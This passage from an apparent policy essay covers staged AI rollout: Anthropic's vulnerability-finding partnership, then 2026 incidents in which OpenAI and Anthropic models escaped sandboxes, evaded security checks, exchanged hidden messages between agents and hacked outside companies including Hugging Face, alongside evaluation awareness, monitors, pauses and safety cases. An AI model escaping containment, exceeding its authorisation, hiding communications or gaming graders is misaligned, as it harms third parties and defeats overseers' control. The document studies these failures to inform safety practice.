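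Anthropic's figures are far larger because they include flaws that nobody has published yet. By early June, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month at the 13 firms he studied. Part of the gap comes from the usual delay before publication. Anthropic says the custom is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. The rest may be flaws still waiting for repair.

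Some partners found large numbers of flaws in their own systems. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times what a similar search with an older Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Many open-source projects, unlike Mozilla and Cloudflare, have no paid engineers to deal with so many flaws.

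In May Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 flaws in open-source projects, 6,202 of them serious. According to a post on the site of the security project Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had repaired 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. In the passage that longform.social quotes, Anthropic says that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. They were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

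These were early figures, and many maintainers had had only a few weeks to make repairs. Even so, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic could not publish details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, but it could have let an independent body check the totals. After five months it claimed 421 repairs, but VulnCheck, a security company, found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledgers did not add up to that number or agree with each other. VulnCheck still considered AI very valuable for finding flaws.

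AI may not remove the repair bottleneck soon. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to attack and repair the same 209 known flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 attacks but only 120 repairs, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. In a separate experiment on five other programs, they tested defensive changes that had stopped the original attack. Another attack still worked in 92 of 524 tests. A defender who counts repairs may therefore overestimate how many flaws are gone.

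A repair also protects only the users who install it, and Mosk cannot observe when they do. Anthropic reported at the launch that Mythos Preview itself can turn a known flaw into an attack before most users have the repair. In June Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them and getting the repairs to users. This seems right, since finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is repaired.

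### How long the window lasts

Defenders would lose their head start if a comparable model's weights became public. Mosk cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, leading Chinese models with public weights, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a model with public weights would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

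The window may last longer because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If public models kept improving at the ordinary rate, they would catch up between March and June 2027. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months, which gives roughly the same period. Together, the estimates give a window of 4 to 14 months from the launch.

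Test results are mixed. On a test of writing attacks on real flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in the summer and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But in Heldt and colleagues' later tests on flaws with no published solutions, the public models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 attacked nearly as well as Claude Opus 5. Those tests covered only five programs, which the researchers chose because they knew them well, and the comparison was with Opus 5 rather than Mythos. The results are still a reason not to rely on the longest estimate.

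Attackers can also get early access by stealing it. In April Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, according to the security company Acalvio. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its own core systems. Stolen access ends the defenders' head start only against the thief, and only until the developer notices and cuts it off. If someone stole the model's weights, defenders would lose their head start against all attackers.

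News of a model can leak too. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on 26 March a configuration error at Anthropic exposed a draft announcement of Mythos. The leak gave no one access to Mythos, but it warned attackers nearly two weeks before the launch that a wave of repairs was coming, which in Gans's model gives them a reason to hurry.

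### Who went without

Glasswing's first partners were all American. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that British banks had still not settled their access at the end of May. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued that a national approach could not work because financial systems are closely connected. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was apparently still negotiating its terms in June. Banks had good reason to want the model. One banker said in Evident's *Much ado about Mythos* that tests had already identified the equivalent of a year's updates and repairs.

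Firms in China and Russia could not join, which Mosk compares to an export control. The flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras used in many countries. Attackers link the infected devices into networks and use them at scale. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms' products. Leaving Chinese products unprotected may harm people outside China. But giving Chinese firms the model would have given a rival state the means of attack, so some exclusion was reasonable. Anthropic could have reduced the harm by scanning widely used Chinese products itself and reporting what it found.

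The restriction also kept Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, from people who wanted it for work outside security, such as medical research or ordinary programming. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, then lost it for nearly three weeks when the government intervened. Mosk does not measure what these people missed, although the value of general access is one of the main factors that determine the length of the window in Gans's model. They could still use Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the meantime, so the loss was probably modest for most of them.

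### Why biology is different

Early access helps software defenders because finding a flaw is most of the work of fixing it, and a company can send the fix to millions of machines in a day. But if a biologist used an AI model to discover how to make a virus more dangerous, the discovery would not protect anyone, and it would be a hazard until somebody developed a vaccine or treatment.

That usually takes far longer than 14 months. Drug trials alone take roughly two to six years, and they begin only after the laboratory work. Covid vaccines reached the public in under a year, but governments spent enormous sums, and scientists already knew which virus they were fighting. A defender preparing for an engineered disease would not know which one to prepare for, and protecting against one would leave all the other possible diseases as threats.

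Some biological defences can improve as fast as software. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and early access to a strong model might help them recognise disguised ones. They could plausibly update their checks within a few months. Laboratories that design diagnostic tests might also benefit. A short period of early access makes sense for these groups, provided the developer vets them as carefully as Anthropic vets people who test attacks on power grids.

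Glasswing's results should not apply to vaccines and treatments. In the bank example, a defender who can repair nothing during the window faces the same 81% chance of a breach at the end as at the beginning, so the delay achieves nothing. The developer must then choose between releasing the ability and withholding it. A developer that hosts its model can block dangerous biological requests and let everyone use the rest. It should keep that block until adequate defences exist, not for a fixed number of months.

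## When the harm comes before release

A developer can block dangerous requests in the model it sells, but to find out what the model can do, it has to run a version that will carry them out. In July 2026, during such a test, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked another company. Staged rollout depends on the earliest stage exposing almost nobody to risk, which is hard to guarantee when the technology can act on other people's computers.

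### The stages inside a laboratory

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each advance.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers and automated training and testing programs | Only its sandbox, if the sandbox works | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for their own work | The internet, company messages, code and internal systems | The model's training, limits on its actions, and monitoring |
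| External deployment | Customers | Whatever customers connect it to | The same, plus filters on requests |

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model's actions can affect. It matters most in the research stage, when the developer knows least about how the model will behave.

Models are also used heavily during the research stage. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers, and the model attempts each task many times. For tasks such as writing software, the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools like a browser or a command line. If an agent interfered with an outside system in one of every 100,000 attempts, a training run of 10 million attempts would produce about 100 cases before the model was released.

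The first phase of a drug trial puts only the volunteers who take the drug at risk, but testing an AI agent with network access puts every system it can reach at risk. Testers may also switch off the agent's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the stage with the fewest users can have the weakest protection.

### A model that kept trying

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a fault it had caught during internal deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around the block.

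In one test, OpenAI asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack, an internal messaging service. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on were instructed to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have undone the leak.

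In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was not enough, because actions that each look acceptable can together have a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion.

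This is roughly how a gate should work. Few people were using the model, somebody noticed the problem, and OpenAI made changes before continuing. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on failures it already knew about. OpenAI published its conclusion that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The same day, its investigators connected a different model to the attack on Hugging Face.

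### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

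In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents that were stuck looked for help elsewhere instead of giving up.

They first took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Then, between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and obtained credentials for its messaging system and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

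METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes several that described the hacking as unethical.

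Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI three days later led to the discovery. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents its staff used for coding, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay in which the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Both results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

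Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three organisations were affected. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In June, the public record still showed no harm from Anthropic's testing.

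OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, and by the security company Irregular, which had meant to prevent it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Claude's unintended targets included some US government websites, and that the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

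### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters in a staged rollout because the developer uses the model's behaviour at each stage to decide whether to begin the next. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 92% on the same task. The models could often tell the difference when asked, but the experiment does not show that they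 behaved differently as a result. Today's models are much more capable than the ones tested.

The rule of three shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate elsewhere is 3/((1 − *a*)*n*) instead of 3/*n*. If *a* is 90%, 3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, although they seem to rule out anything above 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can bound its failure rate elsewhere.

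Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is thinking about how it will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming." Such thinking is harder to detect when the model doesn't write it down. The system card also warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

In the Hugging Face attack, thinking about the grader made the agents behave worse. Most of them already had the right answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the continued hacking did not improve their scores. METR likewise concluded that the agents hacked mainly to understand the scoring, and less to steal answers.

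Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often the model behind the attack compromised infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The lower rate is good for customers, but it means the agents were most dangerous during testing, when OpenAI was relying on the sandbox.

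### Pausing and resuming

OpenAI stopped work at several points in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal use of the long-horizon model | It kept trying to get around limits | Limited use, with new monitoring |
| Late July | Research runs that could execute code or use the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Runs resumed case by case under new controls |
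| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Training resumed, with stricter monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Training resumed without live internet access |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not keep to its instructions well enough | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

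Before the attack, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, but only for models at the "Critical" level of danger, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

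The extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay to research may have cost more than the monitoring or the investigation.

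The incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that a research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool failed, it used a configuration error to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work, and somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says it will not resume training that model.

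The monitoring was much better than in July, but an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a separate control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This removes one source of delay, but a person or an automated system still has to give the order.

### What justified resuming

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after having teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in copies of its research systems. According to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no easy way to get online without OpenAI's monitors noticing. That does not mean no such route existed. The agents did get out of sandboxes and reach the live internet. A few services still needed outside connections for purposes such as logging, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training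 AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and tightened the network's restrictions.

Finding many flaws shows that the searchers were competent, but it also suggests that more remain. OpenAI could estimate how many by having two teams search independently. If each team found 20 flaws and they had 10 in common, there would be roughly 40 in all, of which the teams had found 30. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy flaws, but outsiders would learn more from it than from an assurance that the search went well.

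OpenAI now trains its advanced models on a stored copy of part of the web. Two weeks before it announced this, Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' live internet access, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would find full disconnection worthwhile, because its researchers would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI avoided most of that burden by keeping the connections it needs to run and monitor its experiments, though these are the same connections its agents exploited.

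OpenAI says it will restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those safeguards. Until it does, the limit is a standing restriction rather than a stage in a rollout.

OpenAI had a clearer reason for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This was a sensible reason to stop a release after a summer in which agents had gone far outside their tasks, and OpenAI gave up a flagship product for nearly two months as a result.

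GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI classes it as "High" for its ability to speed up AI research and expanded its monitoring as a result. It is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with test scores for professional work, science and programming. To judge the delay, it would be most useful to compare how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceeded their permissions on the same tasks.

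### Who was protected

Staging arguably worked. OpenAI found the long-horizon model's faults while few people were using it, never released the model behind the attack, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customers or their data. Lessons from it also improved the monitoring of later models, including ones that millions of people now use.

Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test. The men injured in the TGN1412 drug trial had at least volunteered, though they were poorly informed. Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment include containing the risks and telling the people exposed that they are part of it, and neither condition was met in Hugging Face's case. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, so the fault came to light in July partly because the early stage had harmed an outside company that was monitoring its own servers.

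The favourable reading fits the long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra well. The second reading is more convincing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have learned most of the same lessons without the attack. It had evidence of forbidden messages and internet access in May, and it already had monitors it could have applied to the tests. The biologists who tested recombinant DNA in the 1970s used air locks and weakened bacteria from the start, whereas OpenAI added comparable containment after something had escaped.

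The risk of harm before release is a reason to contain the research stage more strictly than the public one, at least while safeguards are off. Dangerous tests are still needed, because a developer that didn't measure its models' hacking ability would learn about it from customers after release.

### Safety cases

Requiring a written safety case before research begins is one way to make that stage safer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as deployment.

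The safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run will not harm outside systems. The developer would then argue that the model is unlikely to try, that the sandbox would hold if it did, and that staff would notice and stop it if the sandbox failed. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If each protection failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But if any model able to leave the sandbox could also hide from the monitors, the chance would be one in a hundred. The safety case therefore has to show how far the protections depend on each other.

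OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

Under the proposed procedure, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, and it should also pause if a newly discovered weakness undermines the case.

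These rules meet several requirements of a good gate, especially the authority to stop. But everyone with a veto works for the developer, and a competitor's launch puts pressure on all of them at once.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators could check whether a safety case is true. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to try this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and in the limits on its coding agents. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

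OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons to keep an unfixed flaw secret, but readers who don't know whether anything is missing cannot tell how far to trust the summary.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether training encouraged models to undermine their developer, whether they can be provoked into it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings,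 and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's, but thezvi argues that they still fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Even with access, if Apollo discovers that a model has been working against its developer, it can tell the public, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop the next training run.
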